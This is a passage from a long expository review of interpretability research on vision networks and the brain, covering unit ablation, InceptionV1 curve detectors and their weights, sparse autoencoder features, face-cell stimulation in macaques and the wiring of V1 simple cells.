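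They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This matters for early layers. A unit that responds only to curves would have low class selectivity, because curves appear in photographs of almost everything, but it could still be a good curve detector and important to the network. The experiment shows that preferring one class doesn't make a unit important, but it leaves open whether clear detectors of other features are important.

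Averaging over classes can also hide what a unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network that classifies 365 types of scene and removed a unit whose top images showed beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

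For more than half of the units in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. More class-selective units tended to have larger worst-class drops, though removing them did not cause more damage overall. The drop in the worst-hit of 365 classes somewhat exaggerates a unit's importance, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the worst-hit classes fit the unit's preferred images so well in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show.

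### Groups of units and the scenes that need them

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of removing small groups of units from the last convolutional layer of the scene network that contains the airplane unit. For each type of scene, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. They ranked the units on training images and used other images to measure the effect of removing groups, so the results don't just reflect units that ranked high by chance.

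The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. The table shows how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and how well it classified all 365 types:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
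| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A small group of units therefore accounts for most of what this layer contributes to recognising a given scene. In the ski resort example, the labels of the most important units also help explain how the network uses them.

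The units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many scenes, which helps reconcile the results with those of Morcos and colleagues. A snow unit can be useful for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, and because it responds to all of them, it will have only moderate class selectivity.

Bau and colleagues also changed units in networks that generate pictures of scenes. When they removed 20 tree units from a network that draws churches, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Activating 20 door units could turn a window into a door but did not produce one in the sky or on a tree. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and neither its preferred images nor a single ablation would reveal this.

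### When ablation and activity mislead

A network may use a unit even if removing it does no harm. Suppose two units detect snow, and a later unit passes on whichever activation is larger. When the two snow units are equally active, removing one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the signal. Networks can also compensate for a removed unit. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which later components partly made up for the loss of an earlier one, to a degree that varied with the input.

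Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise a related problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Training adapts a network to having all its units, so removing one afterwards tests the network in a state it wasn't trained for. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore changes the training objective to favour or discourage selectivity. In follow-up work, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to natural kinds of image corruption. These experiments test whether a network needs class-selective units to work well, but not whether a network with a bed unit uses it to recognise bedrooms. Ablation is still the more relevant test of that.

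Strong activity is also an unreliable sign of importance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares features found by fitting a sparse autoencoder to a vision transformer's activations with features found by fitting one to estimates of how much each activation contributed to the output. In the late layers, the features that drove the classification increasingly differed from the most active ones, which had become inhibitory. A list of the most active features for an image may therefore include some that lower the score of the correct class.

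Removing larger sets of selective units can have quite specific effects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that had learned without labels and developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. Removing each set of units impaired recognition selectively, and the deficits differed between sets.

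### Predicting the brain without the selective units

A unit can also matter for one purpose but not for another. Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, asked whether a network's face, body and scene units are needed to predict how the human brain responds to photographs. They examined 35 trained networks with a standard test from brain imaging, which counts a unit as face-selective if it responds much more to faces than to each of several other categories.

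Dipani and Murty then predicted fMRI responses in the corresponding brain regions from combinations of network units. Removing all the category-selective units hardly affected the predictions, but using only those units made the predictions substantially worse. Other units evidently carry enough information about faces to replace the face units in these predictions. The networks themselves may still need their face units to classify images, since Dipani and Murty did not test the networks' own classifications after removing them.

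Their study also shows that a category label gives little information about a unit's full set of responses. A unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything, but slightly more to faces, can both pass the test for face selectivity. Infinitely many other response profiles can also pass it, just as P and Q share a preferred image.

Across 515 photographs, responses in the face area correlated almost perfectly between people, with a median of 0.98 after correction for noise. Even in the network that matched the brain best, the correlation between the face units and the human face area was 0.32 lower. The mismatch was partly interpretable. For example, responses to human and animal faces differed more in the network units than in the brain. When a scene contained people, responses fell sharply in the brain's scene area but less in the networks' scene units. fMRI averages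 over many neurons, so these results don't rule out a closer match between a network unit and a single neuron.

### Stimulating face-selective cells

Researchers can test whether an animal's brain uses a cell's activity by increasing or suppressing that activity. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a noisy picture, shown for 54 milliseconds, contained a face. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets.

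Before each experiment, Afraz and colleagues measured how selective a site in IT was for faces. Their measure, d′, was the difference between the average responses to faces and to other pictures, divided by the typical spread of the responses. They counted a site as face-selective if d′ was above 1. They stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 others with a weak current for 50 milliseconds, at one of three times after the picture appeared.

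At 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, stimulation at one or more of these times made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often. Only one of the other sites had this effect, and its d′ of 0.94 was just below the cut-off. Stimulation never significantly increased the number of "non-face" choices.

Three further results support the idea that face-selective activity itself was responsible:

- The effect was larger at more selective sites. The correlation was 0.64 for stimulation from 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and 0.54 from 100 to 150 milliseconds.
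- In the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT, there was no significant correlation.
- The effect was stronger when neighbouring sites were also face-selective, so that the current activated a larger cluster of similar neurons.

This is good evidence that later parts of the brain use activity at these sites when a monkey decides whether it has seen a face. However, the current activates many neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't identify the role of any single cell. It also shows only that extra activity can bias a decision, not that the decision normally requires activity at these sites. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, instead suppressed small clusters of face neurons with light or a drug and found that this impaired the ability to tell male faces from female ones.

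The monkeys in the 2006 experiment could give only two answers, so the experiment could not show whether stimulation affected anything other than faces. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (Moeller, Crapse and colleagues, 2017) found that stimulating the centre of a macaque's face-selective patches strongly distorted its perception of faces and had no effect on many other objects. But it also altered the perception of some objects that are not faces, such as apples and cartoon houses. The name "face patch" is therefore too narrow for what the brain uses these areas for.

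The preferred category doesn't fully predict the effects of stimulation either. In *It is not just the category*, Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) attribute the effects on how macaques categorise images to a complex set of interacting factors.

### Representation, use, causal role and organisation

Each of these experiments answers a different question. Hu and colleagues separate four that researchers often run together:

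| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Representation: what information does the activity carry? | Record responses to many inputs, or decode the information from them |
| Use: does later processing depend on that information? | Remove or change the information and check whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected |
| Causal role: what operation does the component perform? | Find an intervention for which competing explanations predict different results |
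| Organisation: how do the components depend on one another? | Disturb them separately and together, and measure the activity between them |

A preferred image gives partial evidence about what a unit represents. The stimulation experiments and the ablation of the bed unit give evidence of use, but they don't establish a causal role, because different operations could produce the same effect. The bed unit might detect beds, bedclothes or the general layout of a bedroom, and removing it could impair recognition of the same classes in each case. Cutting one connection in units P and R does test causal role, because the two possible constructions predict different outputs.

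Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

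Hu and colleagues also argue that researchers should treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Studying a selective unit may be right for some behaviours, but other behaviours may depend on patterns across many units. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode task information after excluding the individual neurons that were selective for it. This suggests studying the whole population, but it doesn't show that the selective neurons have no use.

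### Preferred images as a source of hypotheses

The main defence of feature visualisation is that it suggests hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Critics such as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues accept this. In a conference poster, they recommend the method for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and in their paper they write that their findings do not make it a dead end.

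This defence is a fairly good reply to the theorems, because a hypothesis doesn't need a guarantee if a researcher is going to test it. A researcher who sees that a unit prefers a white pixel beside a black one can then try two grey pixels to find out whether the unit behaves like P or Q. Tests on ordinary photographs can also reveal a silent channel, or show that a unit's weaker responses don't fit its name.

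Treating synthesised images as a source of hypotheses is a weaker defence against the finding that networks process these images differently from photographs. A researcher can still test these hypotheses, but more of them will be wrong if the images mostly depend on routes through the network that photographs don't use. Starting from the dataset images that activate the unit most may then save time. The defence also fails for an auditor who has only the pictures, since Geirhos and colleagues found that altered networks can produce misleading visualisations.

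Tests suggested by a unit's preferred image reveal even less about its use than about its computation. An edge-like image from Lehky and Sejnowski's network would have suggested tests with edges of different tilts and contrasts, and the unit would probably have responded as expected. But those tests would not have led anyone to ask about surface curvature. That question comes from examining the unit's outgoing connections, which the preferred image doesn't show.

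Further tests of a unit's responses also cannot show how it computes them, because P and R give the same activation for every image. Researchers have to examine the parts that produce the response, either by reading the weights, as they have done for InceptionV1's curve detectors, or by tracing the inputs to cells in the cortex.

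## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: testing the label and reading the construction from weights

Curve detectors are probably the best-understood units in InceptionV1. A team at OpenAI spent months studying ten of them. The team measured how the units respond to many images besides the ones that activate them most, then worked out from the network's weights how the units compute those responses.

The ten units are channels in mixed3b, the fifth of the network's early layers. Each responds to curved lines and borders with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each also has its own preferred orientation, the direction in which the curve bulges. Researchers identify a channel by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of mixed3b.

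Calling 3b:379 a curve detector implies that curves themselves activate it, rather than something that often appears with them, such as a clock. It also implies that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that it has no unrelated second trigger, unlike the unit that responds to both cats and cars.

### Seven arguments for the label

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that the label is correct. Four concern the units' responses and three concern their connections:

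| Argument | What the researchers do | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualisation | Synthesise preferred images and check that they show curves | Responses |
| 2. Dataset examples | Check that photographs with strong activations contain curves at the expected orientation, and that weaker activations go with poorer curves | Responses |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Draw curves of many kinds, as well as lines and corners, and record the activations | Responses |
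| 4. Joint tuning | Rotate photographs that activate one unit and check that the next unit takes over | Responses |
| 5. Feature implementation | Read a method for detecting curves from the incoming weights | Connections |
| 6. Feature use | Check that the later units that use the output respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals | Connections |
| 7. Handwritten circuits | Set the weights of a new network by hand and compare its responses with the original's | Connections |

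Both kinds of evidence are needed. Drawn stimuli can distinguish units like P and Q from the previous section, which share a preferred image, but only the connections can distinguish units like P and R.

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation shows what causes a unit to activate, because the optimisation adds everything in the picture to raise the activation. An image prior can also add things, but the pictures for these units showed curves every time, even with a diversity term, so the curves are unlikely to come from the prior. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their seven arguments don't rule out a rare second trigger.

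### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

ImageNet contains almost every kind of curve, but nobody has labelled them by radius and orientation. So in 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, varying both properties step by step. The method comes from neuroscience, where Pasupathy and Connor had used it on cells in V4.

Simple drawings could raise a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The most effective drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's synthesised image. Changing the colours or filling in the shapes made little difference. The units tolerated a wide range of radii, and even a straight edge, which is the limiting case of a curve with an infinite radius, produced some activation if its orientation was right.

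Tight curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did. This is expected, because a tight curve turns through more directions within the same space, and a full circle contains all of them. Sometimes a barely visible change in radius or orientation shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The units are therefore less stable than one would expect from the label, and Cammarata's team suspected that changes to individual pixels could disturb them even more.

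The team drew corners with two straight sides to test whether any shape at the right tilt would activate a unit strongly. A unit responded partially when either side lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner pointed the same way as the curve. The highest activation rose with each step as the team gradually rounded the corners, so curves activate the unit more strongly than corners, but its response falls off gradually between the two.

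For the joint tuning test, the team took photographs that activated one of the ten units and rotated them. The unit's activation followed a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the next unit's activation rose. This is good evidence that the units respond to rotated versions of the same thing. The ten units don't cover every orientation, though. A plot of their activation against the orientation of drawn curves has two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units in the layer respond to curves at two different orientations and partly fill these gaps.

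Drawn curves alone can also mislead researchers. When tested with them, unit 4a:406 in the next layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with some puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so "tilted circle in three dimensions" describes it better.

### Over 800 photographs labelled by hand

Unit 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases across ImageNet. Its total input before the rectifier averages about −200, so it is usually well below its activation threshold. Among the cases that activate it, stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

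Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The sample contained the same number of images from each activation range of width 100, so strong activations were far more common in it than in ImageNet. There were four labels: a curve at about the right orientation, an imperfect curve, an unrelated image, and a curve more than 45 degrees off. The labels matched the activations well. Strong activations went with curves at about the right orientation, weaker ones with imperfect curves, and the most negative inputs with curves more than 45 degrees off.

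The results look worse when each activation band is weighted by how often it occurs. Strong activations are so rare that they carry almost no weight, and most of the images labelled as curves produce weak activation or none. Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern with Monarch butterflies, most of which were not among the Monarch unit's top photographs.

Cammarata's team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, which have a large effect when the feature being counted is rare. Suppose that, of a million image crops, 890,000 don't activate the unit and 1,000 activate it strongly, and that all 1,000 show curves. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the inactive crops as curves, that adds 8,900 false curves. About 90% of the crops labelled as curves will then leave the unit inactive, even if it missed no real curves. The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the labels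 how many curves the unit misses.

The team also questioned whether every case should count equally, since a weak activation has little effect on later layers. They weighted each level of activation by its size:

contribution to expected activation = activation × probability of that activation

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 crops, 900 give no activation, 95 give an activation of 10 each, and 5 give 400 each. The 5 strong crops are 5% of the active ones, but they account for 2,000 of the total activation of 2,950, or 68%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

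That leaves 45% for images with other labels, which is a lot for a unit that supposedly has only one trigger. To find out what activated 3b:379 in these images, the team calculated how much each earlier unit contributed. The total input to 3b:379 is a weighted sum, so each contribution is the earlier unit's activation times its weight. They then synthesised a picture of the combination of earlier features that contributed. For photographs of clocks, which were common among the top images, this can show whether the unit responded to the rim or to something else about the clock. For many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, the synthesised pictures showed faint curves. He had found such curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images, he began to see afterimages of curves.

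These pictures support the label, but they aren't independent evidence. Most of the strong inputs to 3b:379 come from earlier units for lines and curves, so a picture of those inputs will tend to contain lines and curves. If the earlier units had responded to something else in the photograph, the picture might still show a curve.

The labelled photographs show fairly clearly that a curve is present when a unit activates strongly, but they are much weaker evidence that a curve in a photograph will produce a strong activation. The units' responses to drawings that are certainly curves add some support for this second claim, though curves are easier to detect in clean drawings than in photographs.

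### From edges to curves

The weights show how InceptionV1 computes these responses. It does so over five layers:

1. The first layer contains filters for edges and stripes. They often come in pairs with opposite signs, so that one responds to light beside dark and the other to dark beside light.
2. Units in the second layer add up such pairs. They respond to an edge at a given tilt whichever side is brighter, much as unit C responds to a brightness difference in either direction.
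3. The third layer combines neighbouring pieces of edge into short lines and very small curves.
4. The fourth layer, mixed3a, combines these into longer lines and early curve detectors.
5. The fifth layer, mixed3b, combines early curves and lines into the ten curve detectors.

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each channel in the fourth layer to each channel in the fifth, with one weight for each relative position. In the grid that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later detector is therefore excited when the early one is active at successive places along the preferred curve.

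The grid for an early unit with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same curve. If the early unit's orientation differs slightly from the later unit's, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the two match best.

A simplified example shows what the negative weights do. Suppose that a later unit's preferred curve is an arch, and that it receives input from three places along the arch. At each place, early unit A responds to a small arched piece and early unit B to a piece that curves the other way. Both also respond weakly to each other's preferred curve, with an activation of 0.3. The later unit adds A's activations, subtracts B's, subtracts a further 1 and sets negative results to zero:

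| What the image shows at the three places | A | B | A minus B, summed | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three arched pieces | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| One arched piece | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Three pieces curving the other way | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 1, 1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| A busy texture that activates everything | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the busy texture would give an activation of 1.4 and look like a good arch. The early curve detectors in InceptionV1 have a second, weaker peak for curves rotated by 180 degrees, which Cammarata's team called an echo. The later detectors have no echoes, probably because of the negative weights.

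Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared the weights of four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. Each had the same arrangement of weights, rotated by the appropriate angle, although nobody designed the network this way. Someone who understands the connections of one curve detector therefore largely understands the others, which cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Olah and colleagues chose these four units because their weights were especially clean, so other units may fit the pattern less neatly.

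Similar weights help to explain why colour makes little difference. Earlier units that detect a change of colour across a line excite the line detectors, whatever the two colours are, while units that detect a change of colour along the line inhibit them. A border between red and green can therefore activate a line detector as well as one between light and dark can.

The weights also show how later layers use the curve detectors' output, which a preferred image of 3b:379 could not reveal. In the layer after mixed3b, a unit for large circles has positive weights on the different curve detectors, each at the place where its preferred curve would lie on the circle's rim. Another unit responds to curves that face away from a common centre, and its weights put each detector on the opposite side from where the circle unit has it.

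The preferred images also show small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which are still unexplained. The teeth might reflect real objects such as clock faces and spoked wheels, or help the network detect fur. They might also be a side effect of how the circuit suppresses repeated parallel lines. Synthesised images for curve detectors in other networks also have these teeth, and one of the images that most strongly activated a macaque V4 neuron was a round shape with lines sticking out.

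### A network with weights set by hand

If this account of the weights is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this by setting the weights of a new network by hand instead of training it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights.

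*Curve Circuits* compares the two networks' responses to drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-set units' responses are close to those of the InceptionV1 units. The method that the researchers read from the weights is therefore enough to produce such responses. This is a demanding test of their explanation, because a vague or mistaken one would probably not have produced a working detector.

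Similar responses alone can't show that both networks compute them in the same way, because P and R also match. Here, the researchers also had direct evidence of the construction, because they had read the method from InceptionV1's weights. The imitation does not cope with different colours and textures as well as the original does, and drawn curves on plain backgrounds hardly test this. Some of the weights the researchers omitted must therefore matter for photographs.

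### Dog heads and cars

A curve detector adds up similar features along a line. Other circuits in InceptionV1 combine their inputs in different ways.

One four-layer circuit detects dog heads whether they face left or right. ImageNet has over a hundred dog classes, so the network has many units for detecting dogs. In the circuit's first three layers, one set of units responds to left-facing parts and heads, and a mirrored set responds to right-facing ones. The two sets inhibit each other at each stage. A unit in the fourth layer has positive weights on both sets, so it responds to a head facing either way.

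The arrangement resembles unit C. If L and R stand for the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, a simplified version is:

dog head = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

This gives 1 when only one kind of evidence is present and 0 when both are equally strong. The real circuit also has more direct connections from parts to heads, so the two directions probably don't cancel completely.

The positions of the weights matter too. Units that respond to a head with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the excitatory areas for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts end up in the same place.

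A much simpler unit, one that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, might have had many of the same top photographs. The synthesised image for the real unit has an impossible geometry, which suggests that several views are involved. The weights show that separate pathways handle these views and inhibit each other, which the image doesn't show.

Olah's talk also reports an experiment on this kind of circuit, in which removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals. The result supports both the label and the claim that later layers use the unit. The talk gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how often this happened or how much the removal affected other images.

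The network's car detector combines car parts in fixed places, with windows above wheels. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed this layout in *Visualizing Weights* by synthesising a separate picture for the weights at each position in the unit's grid. A photograph with wheels above windows should therefore activate the unit much less. A researcher could test this by rearranging the parts.

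Researchers can't interpret a weight in these later layers, such as 0.8 from channel 217, until they know what the earlier unit responds to. Voss and colleagues compare the task to working out what a computer program does when its variables have no names, and they use synthesised images as the missing names. If one of those images is misleading, the account of the next layer will be wrong too. Researchers therefore still need preferred images to read the weights, but the weights also provide a check on the images, because a misleading image is likely to make the arrangement of weights look senseless.

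### What the weights leave unexplained

Each unit receives input from many others, and researchers usually study only the largest weights. A unit might have one large weight of 1 and 300 small ones of 0.01. If all its inputs have an activation of 1, the small weights together contribute 3 and the large one only 1. Small weights with mixed signs would mostly cancel out, but nobody knows how often this happens. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights explain, and they think these weights could be important for polysemantic units.

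Olah and colleagues found nothing in the curve detectors' weights that suggested another trigger, but they did not understand the role of many small weights. A strong second trigger is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

Connections that span several layers are another difficulty. InceptionV1 often compresses a layer's output into a few channels before applying the larger filters, and these channels tend to be hard to interpret. Researchers skip them by multiplying together the weights on either side, which ignores the rectifier in between. The pictures of curve weights described above come from this shortcut.

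The shortcut can hide a connection completely. Some units in mixed3b detect the borders of objects, partly by combining high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. Fine detail on the left excites one detector and inhibits the other. When researchers multiply the weights through both detectors, the positive and negative effects cancel, so fine detail seems to have no influence. Adding up the weight patterns of unit C's inputs gave a uniform grey for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the effect for particular photographs, because they can then see from the rectifiers' outputs which of the two routes is active.

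The work is also slow, and Cammarata's team spent months on the ten curve detectors after expecting to spend a week. They say that the basic function of most units is clear at a glance and that the extra time went into details. That may be true of curve detectors, whose preferred images turned out to be a good guide to their function, but it is less reassuring for other units, where the first impression still needs testing.

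By 2020 the OpenAI team had examined thousands of units in InceptionV1. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of 10,000 units quite well, and about 80% of those in the early layers. He also said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Units in the later layers are harder to understand, partly because of superposition. For example, some dog units also carry the car feature, and a researcher who named them from their top photographs would have trouble explaining why they receive input from a car detector.

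### Missing members of the curve family

Superposition affects the curve family too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's five early layers. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, which contains most of the curve detectors, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many features as the branch has channels.

Gorton tested the resulting features with drawn curves of varied radius and orientation. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations between those of the known detectors, for which there was no single unit. The network represented these curves in combinations of units, so searching through single units had missed them. Gorton also looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong, to avoid relying only on the most activating ones.

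The autoencoder also split 3b:359, one of the units that respond to curves at two orientations. Of its three main features, one responded to curves at the first orientation, one to curves at the second, and one to a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error in the autoencoder's output and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

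This result fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it. If the two curves rarely occur together, a stronger penalty may favor describing them separately, whether or not later layers treat them separately. Examining the outgoing weights would be a more direct test. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that its examples are typical.

In *Zoom In*, people decided which units belonged to a family. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated this step. The method rotates each image and its mirror image to 16 angles each and records the activations of mixed3b at the matching point in all 32 versions. It then learns features that describe all 32 sets of activations together, using only the original image's activations as input.

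Rotating the image rearranges the 32 sets, so a program can check whether one feature is a rotated or mirrored copy of another. When Gorton grouped the features by this similarity, the groups largely matched the families that people had proposed. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as the geometry of curves and lines requires. A person still has to interpret the two-dimensional map of these groups, but the program made the map without relying on anyone's idea of a curve.

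*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) questions whether the curve detectors are separate features, arguing that they all read from a single continuous representation of curves. Its method resembles a sparse autoencoder but switches on small groups of patterns together instead of individual patterns. The active group indicates what kind of feature is present, and the amounts of the patterns within it indicate which version.

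Two numbers are enough to represent a curve's orientation θ in this way: cos θ and sin θ. A unit that weights them by cos φ and sin φ computes

cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ)

A unit that computes cos(θ − φ) is most active when the curve's orientation θ equals φ. Units with different values of φ would form a family of curve detectors, and a family of ten or 20 would use the same two numbers. After a rectifier, each unit would be active over a range of 180 degrees. Adding cos 2(θ − φ), which requires two more numbers, narrows the range to 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues found additional components of this faster-varying kind in InceptionV1.

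On this view, Gorton's missing curve detectors are further points on the same ring, and the gaps in the family are easier to explain. Ten detectors would sample the ring more coarsely than 20, and the number an autoencoder finds would depend partly on its settings. The label "curve detector" could still be correct for each unit, but the number of detectors would be a poor measure of how many curve features the network has.

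Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, which they made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other shapes. They then tried to recover each shape's known contribution. Their three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97% of the variance, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder, which broke the shapes into pieces. A sparse autoencoder can therefore make one continuous feature look like many separate ones. The test is not evidence that InceptionV1 contains continuous features, because they built the data to fit their own assumption.

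### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the weights in detail. Another network they trained, in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies, classified photographs very badly but still developed curve detectors. Curve detectors therefore seem to be useful for many networks that learn from photographs, even when the architecture and task change.

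Vision transformers are a stronger test because their architecture differs much more from InceptionV1's. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applied the drawn-curve test to features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the second layer of a transformer. Human annotators had already identified several as possible curve detectors. Each of these responded consistently to curves at one angle, and together they covered all angles.

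The transformer's features therefore pass the same kind of test as the ten units in InceptionV1, but they are combinations of units rather than single units. The test also measures only how the features respond, not how the network computes them. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors with filters that cover neighbouring positions, while a transformer can combine information from any two patches, so it could produce the same tuning curves in a different way.

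## How cortex builds edge and dot detectors

Researchers can't read the weights of a cell in the cortex as they can those of InceptionV1's curve detectors, so they propose a wiring that would explain the cell's responses and then look for ways to test it. They have been doing this for the simple cells of V1 for more than 60 years.

### Round fields in a row

A cell in the thalamus has a round receptive field and responds about equally to lines at any tilt. The simple cells that receive its signals respond to lines at one tilt. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) suggested that a simple cell adds up the input from several thalamic cells whose field centres lie in a row. A line along the row excites all of these cells at once, while a line across it excites only a few.

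Suppose three thalamic cells have their centres on neighbouring pixels, one above another. Each computes the brightness of its centre pixel minus the average of the eight pixels around it, and sets negative results to zero. The simple cell adds the three outputs, subtracts a threshold of 0.8 and also sets negative results to zero. Light pixels have a value of 1 and dark pixels 0:

| Stimulus | Thalamic cells | Sum | Simple cell |
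|---|---|---|---|
| Long vertical line through the three centres | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| The same line one pixel to the side | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long horizontal line through the middle centre | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One-pixel spot on the middle centre | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Light everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matches the responses of the cell that Hubel and Wiesel had tested with spots and slits in 1959.

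They explained complex cells, which respond to a line at the right tilt anywhere in the field, by adding another stage. A complex cell would receive input from several simple cells with the same preferred tilt and slightly different positions. In the example, the line one pixel to the side doesn't activate the first simple cell, but it produces a response of 1.45 in a second simple cell whose row lies under it. A complex cell that both simple cells excite would respond equally to the two lines. Unit C, which responds to a brightness difference in either direction, pools its two inputs in the same way.

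Hubel and Wiesel (1968) called this hierarchy "possibly over-simplified". They said their evidence for it was the receptive fields and how cells are arranged in the cortex. They had recorded from one cell at a time, so they had never observed a thalamic cell driving a simple cell. They had devised the wiring to explain the response maps, so the maps could not also test it. Another wiring might produce the same maps. For example, a simple cell could receive input from a round cluster of thalamic cells rather than a row, while inhibitory cells silenced it whenever a line had the wrong tilt.

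### Recording from both ends of a connection

In 1995 Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso tested the first stage directly. They recorded simultaneously from a thalamic cell and a simple cell in a cat, mapped both receptive fields, and used spike timing to work out whether the thalamic cell connected to the simple cell.

The timing method measures how likely the simple cell is to fire just after the thalamic cell does. A simple cell that fires 10 spikes a second has a 1% chance of firing in any given millisecond. If this chance jumps to 4% a few milliseconds after each spike of the thalamic cell and quickly drops back, the thalamic cell probably excites the simple cell through a single synapse. Two cells that merely respond to the same stimulus also tend to fire together, but the delay between their spikes isn't as short and regular.

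Hubel and Wiesel's proposal predicts that a thalamic cell excited by light in the centre of its field should connect to a simple cell if that field lies over a strip where light also excites the simple cell, but not if it lies over a strip that responds to dark. Reid and Alonso found this pattern: the probability of a connection was high when the thalamic field lay anywhere along a strip of the same kind, and connections from cells of the opposite kind were extremely rare. They concluded that the outline of the simple cell's field, and so its preferred tilt, takes shape at the first synapse between thalamus and cortex.

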